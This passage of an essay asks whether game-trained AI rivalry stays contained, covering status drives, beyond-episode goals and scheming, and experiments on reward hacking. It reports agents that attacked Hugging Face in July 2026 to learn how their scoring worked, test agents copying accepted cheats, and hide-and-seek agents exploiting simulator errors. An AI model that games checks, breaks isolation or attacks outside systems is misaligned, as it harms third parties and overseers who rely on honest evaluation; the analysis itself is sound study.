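*The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) explains why such a taste might spread. Suppose five animals repeatedly choose between two actions, and each earns a point for every other animal that chooses the opposite action. If they all choose at random, each averages 2 points. Now suppose one always takes the second action while the other four learn from experience. The learners shift toward the first action until both actions earn them the same average score, which happens when they take the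 second a third of the time. The stubborn animal then averages $4 \times 2/3$, or about 2.67 points, while the learners still average 2.

A Chicken agent that enjoyed playing hawk for its own sake would have a similar advantage, because opponents that learn would lose too much by resisting it. McNamara and colleagues cite earlier work which found that selection leads learners to overvalue what they gain from the less cooperative of two actions. This matters more in some games than in others. In their own hawk–dove simulations, the pressure for individuals to evolve different tastes was very weak.

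An automated search over reward functions produced altruists in Clean Up. A similar search could produce a taste for dominance if it selected agents by their individual success, even though programmers don't select AGIs by how many offspring they have.

### Why chess has no pecking order

Positions in a ranking are zero-sum in one sense, since nobody can move up a place unless somebody else moves down. Status can therefore seem zero-sum like chess, which makes self-play look like a natural model of status rivalry. But the payoffs in Chicken are not zero-sum, because the two agents' points add up to 0 if both play dove, 3 if one yields and −20 if both play hawk. Each agent prefers that the other yield, but both prefer to avoid a fight.

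A chess player has no such reason to yield, because deference gains the player nothing in a zero-sum game. Rachum and colleagues' definition of dominance also doesn't apply to chess. It requires two stable outcomes, one better for each agent, but in a two-player zero-sum game a given player's expected score is the same in every equilibrium. A weak chess player loses to a strong one because of worse moves, and would lose just as often without knowing who the opponent was.

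Standard self-play also lacks individuals to rank. When one network controls both sides, anything it learns about yielding applies to both. It may learn to play differently as White and as Black, but each copy plays both colors, so neither has a lasting position above the other. Researchers can rank past versions of the network by Elo rating, but no version yields to another because of its rating.

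Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, distinguish groups that interact anonymously from groups whose members recognize one another. They argue that recognition allows reciprocity, alliances and strategic cheating. They also note that as players improve at a two-player zero-sum game, their options narrow to a few strategies that beat one another in a cycle, and they encounter little that is new. AlphaZero's training could not have produced a pecking order, so the lack of one is not evidence against the emergence inference.

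### Elections among language models

Copies of one network can have different ranks if something tells them apart. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of the same small model rate movie reviews, then showed each copy the other's ratings. He labeled one a senior expert and the other a junior trainee. The junior moved toward its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%, but the prompt had assigned these ranks.

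In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) let authority form among 18 simulated villagers without assigning it. They measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals, and found that agents who proposed more had more authority, which is close to true by definition. They had also designed the agents to notice when someone was conferring status.

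*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent experiment, which varied the reward for holding a high position. Language models played in groups of five. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could contribute some to a common pool, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. A contributor got back only 0.32 of each token it put in, so before any fines or rewards, an agent ended up with more tokens by contributing nothing. One agent served as manager and could see all contributions and spend tokens to fine or reward the others. Every five rounds, the agents campaigned, exchanged private messages and voted for a manager.

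In most of the experiments the manager received no salary. Seyedin and colleagues then tried paying the manager 5 extra tokens per round. The table shows how many private deals each model offered per 100 turns, in groups where all five agents were the same model:

| Model | No salary | Salary of 5 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
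| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Three models began offering deals only when the position paid. Deal-making also fell when the manager had to give up 3 tokens per round. Clara would behave this way, and it fits each agent's instructions to maximize its own earnings.

Claude's and Qwen's deals without a salary don't show a status drive, because even an unpaid manager could raise its own income by using fines and rewards to increase contributions. Some of the "deals" counted were also only proposals to match contributions. Each condition had just five trials, and the researchers give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise.

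Leadership rarely changed. In single-model groups, the first elected manager won all 27 elections. In mixed groups, the manager lost only 4 of 48. The other members split their votes among several challengers rather than uniting behind the incumbent.

These models had learned from human writing about bosses and elections, so they may have been imitating human hierarchies. The Chicken agents had no human examples to imitate, so their behavior is better evidence that competition alone can produce rank, even though their game is far simpler.

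### Does it matter why an agent wants rank?

People who had lost control of their government to a superhuman AGI would hardly care whether it wanted power for its own sake or needed it for something else. Either kind of agent could lie, form alliances and punish opponents to gain power.

The motive matters more before that point, because it affects what might stop the agent. Clara would give up running for club president if the post's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, whereas Boris might sacrifice other things to hold it. Taking away the benefits of rank should therefore work on an agent like Clara, as it partly did in the election experiment. But the experimenters controlled everything a manager could gain. Outside a game, influence helps with so many goals that nobody could remove all its benefits.

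Giving agents what they need without a contest might not help much either. Leimar and Bshary tried versions in which part of reproduction didn't depend on rank. Low-ranking animals then fought less, since they could do reasonably well by avoiding fights. But top-ranking animals generally fought more, and a superhuman agent would have good reason to expect to be at the top.

An agent that seeks rank only as a means could, in one respect, be more dangerous than Boris. Boris needs other people to admire him, so he has some reason to keep them around, though he might manipulate them terribly. An agent that wanted high standing only to gain control of factories and computers would no longer need anyone's deference once it had that control.

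## Games that reset and lives that continue

High rank is useful only while it lasts, and AlphaZero could not carry rank from one game to the next. Each chess game began with all 32 pieces and no advantage for the previous winner. By contrast, a club player who wins on Monday comes back on Tuesday with a higher rating, a new admirer and perhaps an enemy.

The containment inference assumes that an arena could contain an AGI as the game contains AlphaZero. But when the organizers of a chess league reset the board, the players still remember their earlier games. Whether this matters depends on what persists after a reset and how far beyond it an agent has reason to plan.

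### What a reset erases

Some resets erase much more than others:

| | AlphaZero | Chicken agents | Club player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board and resources | Start over | Start over | The pieces start over, but money and fatigue carry over |
| Memory of particular games | None | None | Kept, imperfectly |
| Learned habits | Kept in the network | Kept in the network | Kept in the brain |
| Other players' attitudes | None, since one network plays both sides | Kept as habits in the other networks | Kept, and passed on to people who weren't there |

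AlphaZero's parameters change after a loss, but it can't look back at the game or recall who won. Only a tendency survives the reset, much as someone can be wary of dogs without remembering being bitten.

Such tendencies preserved the pecking order that Rachum and colleagues observed in Chicken, although every episode lasted only one round.

### What a reputation is worth

Suppose that Clara, who plays for prize money, can build a reputation for fair play by turning down a shabby win. This costs her 3 points now. At each later meeting, people who know about it treat her better, which is worth 1 point. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return from $n$ later meetings is

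$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} 0.9^k = 9(1 - 0.9^n)$$

| Later meetings before the reset | Return | Return minus cost |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | −3.00 |
| 3 | 2.44 | −0.56 |
| 4 | 3.10 | +0.10 |
| 10 | 5.86 | +2.86 |
| No reset | 9.00 | +6.00 |

The reputation is worth building only if at least four meetings come before the reset, so Clara should play fair early in a long season and stop near the end. The same reasoning applies in reverse to making an enemy. If a dirty trick gained her 3 points and the victim's grudge lost her 1 point at each later meeting, the trick would be worth playing with three meetings left but not with four.

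Even without a reset, a reputation may not be worth building. With a discount factor of 0.7, an endless series of meetings returns only 2.33 points, and the factor has to exceed 0.75 for the return to exceed the points given up to build the reputation. The chance that a life might end at any time has the same effect as discounting. If there were always a 90% chance of another meeting and Clara didn't discount, her expected return would again be 9 points.

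Boris, who wants admiration for its own sake, needs less time. If the onlookers' approval is immediately worth 1 point to him, his net loss from the fair gesture is 2 points, and three later meetings are enough to make that up. If their approval is worth more than 3, he will make the gesture even in the last round before the reset. Frequent resets can therefore discourage an agent that seeks standing as a means, but they have much less effect on an agent with a status drive, provided someone is watching.

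### How far ahead training rewards planning

Clara knows how many meetings remain. A trained agent may never have had that kind of information, so the relevant period is how far ahead its training rewarded it for planning. That period can differ from both the length of an episode and the length of the training run.

In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the *intuitive episode* from the *incentivized episode*. The intuitive episode is whatever natural-looking unit the programmers call an episode, such as one game or one conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training directly penalizes the agent for ignoring the action's consequences. If a training run starts on January 1 and ends on July 1, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, because nothing that happens later can affect the training,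 and it may be far shorter.

AlphaZero's chess training ran for nine hours, but the algorithm scored each position by the result of its game, so the incentivized episode was a single game. In language models, the incentivized episode can more easily differ from what programmers would call an episode. A language model predicts text one small piece, or token, at a time, so programmers might think of each token as an episode. Carlsmith points out that standard training also pushes the model to do work that helps it predict later tokens.

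Training that ignores the distant future can still produce an agent that cares about it. Carlsmith imagines rewarding an agent for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. An agent that wants as many coins as possible over all time might collect just as many in that period as one that cares only about those ten minutes. Similarly, evolution has been running for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected anyone for caring about the next trillion, but some people do care about what happens then.

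An agent that wants to top a chess league's table tonight might play exactly like one that wants to top every table forever. When the season ended, the first agent would be satisfied, but the second would have a reason to look for another league.

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes two ways an agent might acquire such a *beyond-episode goal*. The goal might develop along with the agent's skills, as in the coin example. Or training might favor the goal because of what it leads the agent to do. If an agent understands how its training works and thinks good scores will bring it power later, it has a reason to score well whatever it ultimately wants. Carlsmith calls such agents schemers.

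Whether a long-range goal survives also depends on what Carlsmith calls *slack*, which is how much training tolerates behavior that earns less than the maximum reward. A chess agent that spent some of its thinking time on next year's reputation would lose a few extra games. Strict training, which has little slack, would tend to correct this, while looser training might not. But even strict training can't remove a long-range goal that doesn't hurt performance during training.

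This argument is about what training permits, not how often such goals arise. A reader objected that the incentivized episode is a confused concept, and that Carlsmith treats some outcomes as impossible by definition when they may only be rare. Carlsmith admits that the boundary is hard to draw. For example, a manager might reward an agent today for decisions that look likely to raise profits in ten years. If the manager judges well, the agent could earn the most reward by really caring about those profits, even though no reward arrives after today.

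Long episodes can also make these distinctions matter less. An agent that cares only about the current episode may still hide its aims if people could shut it down partway through. *Scheming AIs* notes that if the episode lasts a year, the agent's behavior could look much like a schemer's.

### Incentives that cross episodes

Programmers can also be wrong about where the incentives stop. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

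| | Agent defected last round | Agent cooperated last round |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent defects now | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Agent cooperates now | −1 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round and lowers the reward in the next round by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating is a small investment like the one Clara was considering. But Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agents were supposed to maximize only the current round's reward and defect.

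Agents trained with a basic reinforcement learning algorithm did defect. The researchers then added an outer loop, similar to the one in Capture the Flag, that replaced the worst fifth of the agents with copies of the best fifth. With this loop, agents often cooperated, especially when the population was large and the replacements were frequent. The researchers did not change the rewards or the discount factor.

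Krueger and colleagues identified two causes and tested each separately. An outer loop can compare agents over several rounds, so it may favor those that invest. When they used a different outer loop, cooperation appeared if the loop added up the reward from several rounds and disappeared if it counted only one.

The other cause is a correlation between tending to cooperate and starting a round in the column with higher rewards, since an agent that tends to cooperate has usually just cooperated. To test this, the researchers removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. Cooperating mostly earns 0 during a streak of cooperation, while defecting mostly earns −0.5 during a streak of defection. The estimates can therefore make cooperation look about as good as defection, although defecting would earn more in any given round.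 In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. In another set of five, which Carlsmith reproduces, two agents did so.

These agents were extremely simple, and some had only one adjustable number. They had no concept of the future and didn't plan for it. The experiment shows that a learning algorithm can make an agent *behave* as though it cares about later episodes without giving it a goal that extends beyond the current one.

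The agents also needed a way for one round to affect the next. Chess doesn't provide one, since no move can change the next game's starting position. An outer loop that selected chess agents over a hundred games would find no strategies that span games unless losing an early game could help win a later one. The same loop might find many in a league with spectators, because spectators carry their opinions from one match to the next.

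Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by *context swapping*, which rotates agents through separate copies of the environment. An agent that cooperates then benefits whichever agent arrives next. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with small populations and very frequent replacements. A league could do something similar by moving players to a new town after every match, so that no player stayed long enough to benefit from its reputation.

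But context swapping failed in a simulation with an audience, where a program predicted which news articles users would click. The program's choice of top article changed both users' interests and how likely they were to return. Adding the outer loop made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, even with context swapping. At low accuracy, the outer loop caused less change than ordinary training, and it caused more only once accuracy passed 60%. If that pattern holds elsewhere, tests on weak agents could make an arena look safer than it is.

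### AlphaStar's league

Games can reset while the opponents stay the same. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained DeepMind's AlphaStar in a league of such opponents. StarCraft II is a video game in which players build an economy and an army. A match takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions.

Self-play can go round in circles in this game. An agent learns strategy A to beat B, then C to beat A, and may then lose to B again. The training program therefore saved frozen copies of the agents as they learned and used them as opponents. Over 44 days, 12 learning agents produced almost 900 distinct players:

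- Three *main agents*, one for each of the game's playable races, trained against one another and against the frozen players. They met the frozen players that beat them most often.
- Three *main exploiters* played only against the current main agents, looking for weaknesses.
- Six *league exploiters* looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

The training program sometimes reset exploiters to their starting parameters, which came from imitating human games. This erased what they had learned in the league, which starting a new match does not do.

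The matchmaking program chose the main exploiter's target, so the exploiter's focus on one opponent isn't evidence of a grudge. The frozen players couldn't learn from a defeat or retaliate. AlphaStar's inputs also started afresh with each match, so it could learn a general defense against a trick but couldn't remember which opponent had used it.

The league was needed partly because a network's parameters don't reliably preserve what it learned earlier. In a simplified comparison, Vinyals and colleagues measured each agent's win rate against the earlier version of itself that it found hardest to beat. Agents trained by plain self-play averaged 46%, while those that played half their games against frozen players averaged 71%. The frozen players served as a memory outside the network by keeping the learners in practice against strategies they would otherwise have forgotten how to beat.

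AlphaStar's final ratings placed it above 99.8% of ranked human players. It played those matches on an anonymous account, without information about who its opponents were. Vinyals and colleagues say these conditions make the ratings a fair estimate of its strength, but not a direct measure of how well people could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. The matches therefore can't show how such an agent would treat someone it expected to meet again.

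### Winners, losers and early luck

In a continuous life, an early win can make later ones easier. Imagine two equally skilled players who each start with one supporter. Each player's chance of winning a match equals their share of the supporters, and each win attracts one more. Over a very long career, every possible division of the supporters is equally likely, so in half of such careers one player ends up winning more than three quarters of the matches through luck alone. If both players went back to one supporter after each match, each would win about half.

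Winning and losing can also change the competitors. *Game theory in biology* defines a *winner effect* as an animal's increased tendency, after a win, to beat individuals it hasn't met before. A *loser effect* is an increased tendency to lose to such individuals after a loss. Since the new opponents know nothing about the earlier fights, the animal must carry something over in its body or behavior. These effects are common but not universal.

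*Aminergic Control of Social Status in Crayfish Agonistic Encounters* reports 16 pairings between a large crayfish that had become subordinate in a fight the day before and a smaller, unfamiliar one that had not. The larger animal won once and the smaller one won 13 times. This doesn't prove that the first loss caused the later ones, because the losers may have been poor fighters to begin with.

*The making of winners (and losers)* (2016), by Laskowski, Wolf and Bierbach, avoids much of this problem by studying the Amazon molly, a fish that produces genetically identical offspring, so inherited differences couldn't explain the results. The researchers gave young mollies repeated wins, repeated losses or a mixture during their first two months, then observed their ranks as adults. Fish that had only won consistently ranked at the top. Fish that had only lost tended to rank in the middle, and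 those with mixed experience generally ranked at the bottom, even though they had won more often than the constant losers. Early experience clearly had a lasting effect, but it wasn't as simple as each win adding a little confidence.

Humans may carry over less from one game to the next. In *Investigating experiential effects in online chess using a hierarchical Bayesian analysis*, Gee, Seese and colleagues (2025) studied one-minute and three-minute games on the website Lichess. Their data included more than 590,000 one-minute games by 36 players of moderate to high ability and nearly 200,000 by 23 grandmasters. Any effect of a win or loss on the next game should have shown up, because Lichess pairs people with opponents of similar rating and the grandmasters started 89% of their one-minute games within five minutes of the previous one. The researchers found little evidence of an effect shared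 by all players, whether they looked at the previous game or the previous ten, although some individuals seemed to have one.

Online chess players carry on from one game to the next even though the board resets, so a continuous life isn't enough by itself to make winners keep winning. Their opponents are mostly strangers, and a chess player gains nothing by deferring to a confident one. The statistical model also treated winner and loser effects as equally strong, so it could have missed a pattern like the one in many animals, where losing has the longer-lasting effect.

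AlphaZero's training has no obvious counterpart to the mollies' experience, since one network plays both the winner and the loser of every game. Brain-like AGIs would be separate individuals, each learning from its own history. If one generalized from a few early defeats to all rivals, it might become timid even though no one programmed it to be, and an identical copy with better luck might become a bully.

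### Agents that never stop learning

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI agents should live in continuous streams of experience rather than short episodes. Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They wrote that language models typically carried little or nothing from one conversation to the next and aimed only at results within the current one. With continuous experience, a health assistant could follow someone's sleep and diet for months, and a science agent could spend years looking for a new material.

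An agent that learns throughout its life without being reset would have time to build a reputation, and perhaps a reason to. Silver and Sutton list many signals from the world that could serve as rewards, including profit, exam results and "likes." If the agent were rewarded for likes, it would have a social reward, even if its programmers thought of likes as a measure of usefulness.

Agents can already carry some things between tasks without learning in this sense. Software can save a language model's notes and show them to the model the next day, and an account on a social network keeps its followers overnight. The agents on Moltbook accumulated upvotes for weeks. An agent can read in a saved note that someone cheated it, which is enough for a grudge. But saving notes doesn't change the model's parameters, so deleting the notes restores the original agent. Sutton has since founded a company,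 Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

Brain-like AGI by definition learns continually, which complicates testing an arena. DeepMind could test the finished AlphaZero and know that the same network would play tomorrow. A brain-like AGI that behaved well in its first season would be a somewhat different agent by its second, partly because of what it had learned in the first.

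*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, by Byrnes, describes two dilemmas that follow from this. The first is whether to let an AGI's gut reactions keep updating or to freeze them. In a chess league where referees label conduct as fair or unfair, an AGI that kept updating might discover a way to cheat that referees don't recognize, and their approval would teach it to feel fine about that. An AGI with frozen reactions would feel bad only about the kinds of cheating it had met before the freeze.

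The second dilemma is whether to lock in the AGI's values, such as the belief that torture is bad. If they aren't locked in, nobody can work out what the AGI will want after its technology and understanding have changed radically. But locking them in prevents the AGI from improving morally, and the fixed values may break down in a world they don't fit.

AlphaZero has neither problem because checkmate meant the same thing throughout its training. People face both, and Byrnes says the dilemmas would exist even if AGI were impossible, since they also apply to future generations of humans. He finds every option intuitively unacceptable, and says he used to reject one plan because of one side of a dilemma, then reject its replacement because of the other.

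As with gut reactions, he leans toward leaving values open to change, and notes that humans already live this way. Silver and Sutton similarly suggest that users' feedback could keep adjusting an agent's reward function and correct it when it goes wrong. That would help with mistakes users notice, but not with cheating that goes undetected.

Byrnes also hopes that an AGI would use foresight to protect the values it cares about, much as a recovering gambler might avoid casinos. This would help only if the AGI had good values when it started protecting them. An AGI that cared deeply about being admired could use the same foresight to protect that desire from programmers who had come to regret it.

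Keeping an AGI in a stable environment would postpone some of these changes but not prevent them. Byrnes thinks rigorous armchair philosophy alone could transform an AGI's understanding of the world, even if it never used a new technology. Even if an arena had the same rules, opponents and prizes every season, the AGI might come to see the contest differently just by thinking about it between matches.

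## Closed simulators and open worlds

An AGI that came to see its contest differently could act on that view only if its environment allowed it to do something other than play. When AlphaZero plays Go, it can only place a stone on one of the board's 361 points or pass, so it has at most 362 actions. None of them affects the opponent's concentration, the clock or the referee. The containment inference treats AlphaZero's good behavior as evidence that rivalry stays inside a game, but AlphaZero would stay inside the game whatever its objective, because it has no way to act outside it.

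People would want an AGI to answer questions or run a laboratory, so they would have to give it actions that affect the world. They therefore couldn't make its motives irrelevant by building it an arena with no way out, as a defender of the inference might propose. Such an arena might nearly work for a system that only plays board games, but even then the system's moves would carry information to anyone watching. A player that chose between two equally good moves forty times in a game could send 40 bits, enough for five letters of text.

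### Adding one action at a time

Suppose DeepMind gives AlphaZero new actions one by one and trains it further after each addition, because otherwise the network wouldn't have learned when to use them. Suppose a second program gets the same actions but, like Boris, wants the people watching to admire it.

The first new action plays a loud noise in the opponent's ear. Suppose this raises the player's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. If every game ends in a win or a loss, the expected score rises from 0 to 0.1, so training will favor making the noise. Nothing in the reward function makes it unsporting. In self-play both sides would learn to do it, and the average score would go back to zero. Now suppose the referee makes a player forfeit the game if he catches it, with probability $q$. The expected score becomes

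$$0.1(1-q) - q$$

which is positive only if $q$ is below about 9%. With a stricter referee, the program would learn to keep quiet.

The admiration-seeker also has to consider its reputation. Suppose a win earns it 10 units of admiration and being exposed as a cheat loses it 20. An extra 5% chance of winning is worth half a unit, so making the noise is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 2.5%. The same holds if the rules don't mention noise, as long as the spectators would disapprove.

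The second new action drains the opponent's clock. A score-maximizer would use up all of the opponent's time on its first turn and win. After that, it would learn almost nothing about Go from training. The admiration-seeker would gain little from such wins, because nobody would admire it for winning that way. It might steal a few seconds in a difficult position if nobody would notice. It might also give a struggling opponent an extra minute, at some risk to its own score, because spectators like generosity.

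The third new action lets the program talk to the judge. Whether the score-maximizer has a reason to do so depends on how the programmers compute the reward. If software works out the score from the final board, the judge's opinion doesn't affect the reward, so the program has no reason to talk to him. If the software records whatever result the judge announces, talking to him may be an easier way to get a good result than playing well. The admiration-seeker has a reason to talk to him in either case, because he is part of its audience. Even after the result was final, it could seek his admiration by explaining how deep its winning move had been.

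Programmers could therefore remove a score-maximizer's interest in the judge without taking away its ability to speak. They couldn't do this for an admiration-seeker, because the admiration it wants is in other people's heads. They would have to put the audience inside the arena as well, perhaps as simulated spectators. An AGI might be content with those, but if it understood that they were simulated, it might care more about the people running the simulation.

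### Could a narrow goal become a general one?

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) use a thought experiment to argue that AlphaZero could keep finding more ways to win but could never develop general goals by itself. An agent can acquire new beliefs just by learning, they say, but a new desire has to come either from a desire the agent already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. To act in many different contexts, an agent needs desires that can direct its behavior across them, which they call *productive* desires. It can't derive these from unproductive ones, so AlphaZero could go on improving itself without ever becoming a general agent.

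This fits well with the reward inference but gives less support to containment. Jebari and Lundborg accept that people could create a general agent on purpose, which is what the builders of a brain-like AGI would be trying to do. They also say they examine only one of several routes to superintelligence.

The desire to win at Go seems unproductive while winning depends only on the stones. Once clocks and judges can affect the result, the same desire gives an agent reasons to learn about them. If opponents could be ill or miss their trains, the agent would also have reasons to care about medicine and railway timetables. An agent can therefore have reasons to act in many contexts without having a general desire, as long as those contexts affect the one thing it wants.

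### Hide-and-seek

The thought experiment assumes that the programmers know which actions they have added, but an OpenAI experiment shows that they may not. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used self-play to train agents at hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. After a preparation phase, the hiders earned +1 on each step if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers earned the opposite. No agent earned anything for touching a box or a ramp.

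After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to jump in. The hiders responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building anything. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and "surf" it to the shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground, so an agent on top of a box could grip it and ride it.

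OpenAI acknowledged that its researchers hadn't known the environment supported some of these strategies. Other agents exploited errors in the simulated physics. Packt Hub describes hiders that forced the ramps out of the play area, and seekers that launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

In an interview with Quanta Magazine, the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn pointed out that self-play's successes had all come in settings that programmers could simulate perfectly. A chess program reproduces the game exactly, so an agent has no simulation errors to exploit. A physics simulator is only approximate, and an agent may do well in it by learning where the approximation fails.

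In rare cases, the hiders also learned to pick up a box and run away with it forever. Baker and colleagues discouraged this with a 10-point penalty for going too far outside an 18-meter square. The agents could still leave, so the penalty would deter them only if they couldn't gain more by leaving. Staying hidden instead of being visible is worth 2 points per step. A 10-point penalty on every step would outweigh that gain, but five steps of hiding would offset a single penalty, and the main part of each game lasted 144 steps.

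None of this suggests that the hiders wanted to escape or to outrank anyone. They ran away because distant hiders are hard to see.

### The July 2026 incident

Language models with real tools have since gone much further outside their tests. In July 2026, during OpenAI's tests of its models' cybersecurity skills, some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board in about five days. Roughly 700 of them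 took part in the attack.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be attacked in the way the instructions require. The agents therefore looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They wrongly believed that the scoring software would check how they had reached their answers as well as whether the answers were right. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

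The scoring software corresponds to the judge in the thought experiment. The agents thought their scores depended on something outside the task, so they investigated it. The second premise of the containment inference is that a game contains everything that affects the agent's reward. For an agent that reasons about its situation, an arena also has to contain everything the agent *believes* might affect its reward, which is much harder to arrange.

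Some of the agents' behavior looked like leadership. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some agents acted as recruiters, pressing others to run experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. But the agent that assigned the work had an impossible task of its own, and the work might help with that task, so it had a reason to lead even if it had no drive for status.

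The recruits are more puzzling, since they risked their own scores for the group. This is partly because recruiters looked for agents that had little chance of success left to lose. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers," and one researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some cases. Wanting to help a group is different from wanting its admiration, although both can lead to the same sacrifice. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether the recruits would have taken the same risks if no other agent could learn who had taken them.

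Wijk and colleagues' investigation relied heavily on AI to read the records, and the AI made errors that they didn't always catch quickly. They also didn't investigate how the behavior had arisen in training. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, despite recognizing that it was unethical and outside their task. But these agents weren't typical of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The group may have given them an excuse to do what they were already inclined to do.

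### How cheating spreads between agents

Controlled experiments can separate the influence of a group from the inclinations of those who join it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Some agents could also see a record of their teammates' code, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Vaid usually planted the first cheat.

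These results are for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What Vaid added | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---:|---:|
| A sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, with no teammates' code in view | 6% | 44% |
| One teammate's accepted cheat | 44% | 96% |
| A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A message from the cheater recommending the cheat | 64% | 63% |
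| A warning from an honest teammate | 64% | 21% |
| Six honest teammates whose code had failed | 0% | 14% |

In networks of 256 agents, where no label showed whether code had passed, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid expected AI agents to respond to a group's approval much as people do, and reasonably describes the spread of cheating as social influence. But an agent can be influenced by others without wanting their admiration. Vaid offers two explanations for the copying, neither involving status. The "accepted" label may act as permission, and the teammate's code shows the agent a method that works.

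The results support both explanations. Many agents cheated after reading one sentence about acceptance, with no teammate to impress. The cheater's recommendation made no difference, although an agent that wanted its teammates' approval should have cared about it. Agents copied a teammate's cheat somewhat more often (84 times out of 84) than the same cheat presented as their own earlier work (72 out of 84). This suggests that they gave some weight to what others did, but people in the dot experiment did too, and those people were looking for good information. An experiment on status would need to vary what teammates thought of the agent while keeping the value of the cheat the same.

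### What carries over from games

Cheating also carried over between tasks in Vaid's experiments, but mostly within the same conversation. When agents faced a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Habits that training builds into a model's parameters may last longer. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which language models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved in unrelated tests. If rivalry learned in a game spread in the same way, an arena could fail to contain it even if the agent never left the arena during training.

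Experiments with games have mostly looked at skills. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a negotiation game. Each model played both sides, as in AlphaZero's training. The training included no mathematics problems, but one small model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Another model gained only 2 points.

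Liu and colleagues looked for habits of thought that the models used both in games and in mathematics. The models worked through problems case by case in 72% of the late game records and 71% of the mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values, which is useful in poker, in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the mathematics solutions. Training on a single game helped mainly with similar games. A model trained only on poker won 92% of its matches at an unfamiliar dice game against models trained on the other two games, while the model trained only on negotiation won 1%.

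An agent's skills can also carry over less well as it masters its game. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that self-play rewarded only by wins and losses tends to teach tricks specific to the game. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an example from reinforcement learning on games in which some players hide their roles. Extra training raised the model's win rate in familiar games from 81% to 86%, but lowered it in unfamiliar games from 54% to 45%. When the model had to deceive others, training raised its win rate against one opponent from 52% to 74%, but left it at 37.5% against another. The model seems to have learned to fool a particular opponent rather than to deceive in general.

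The hide-and-seek agents had mixed results too. Baker and colleagues trained them on five new tasks, and they did better on three than agents without hide-and-seek experience. On one of the other two, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, even though the hiders had built shelters for millions of games.

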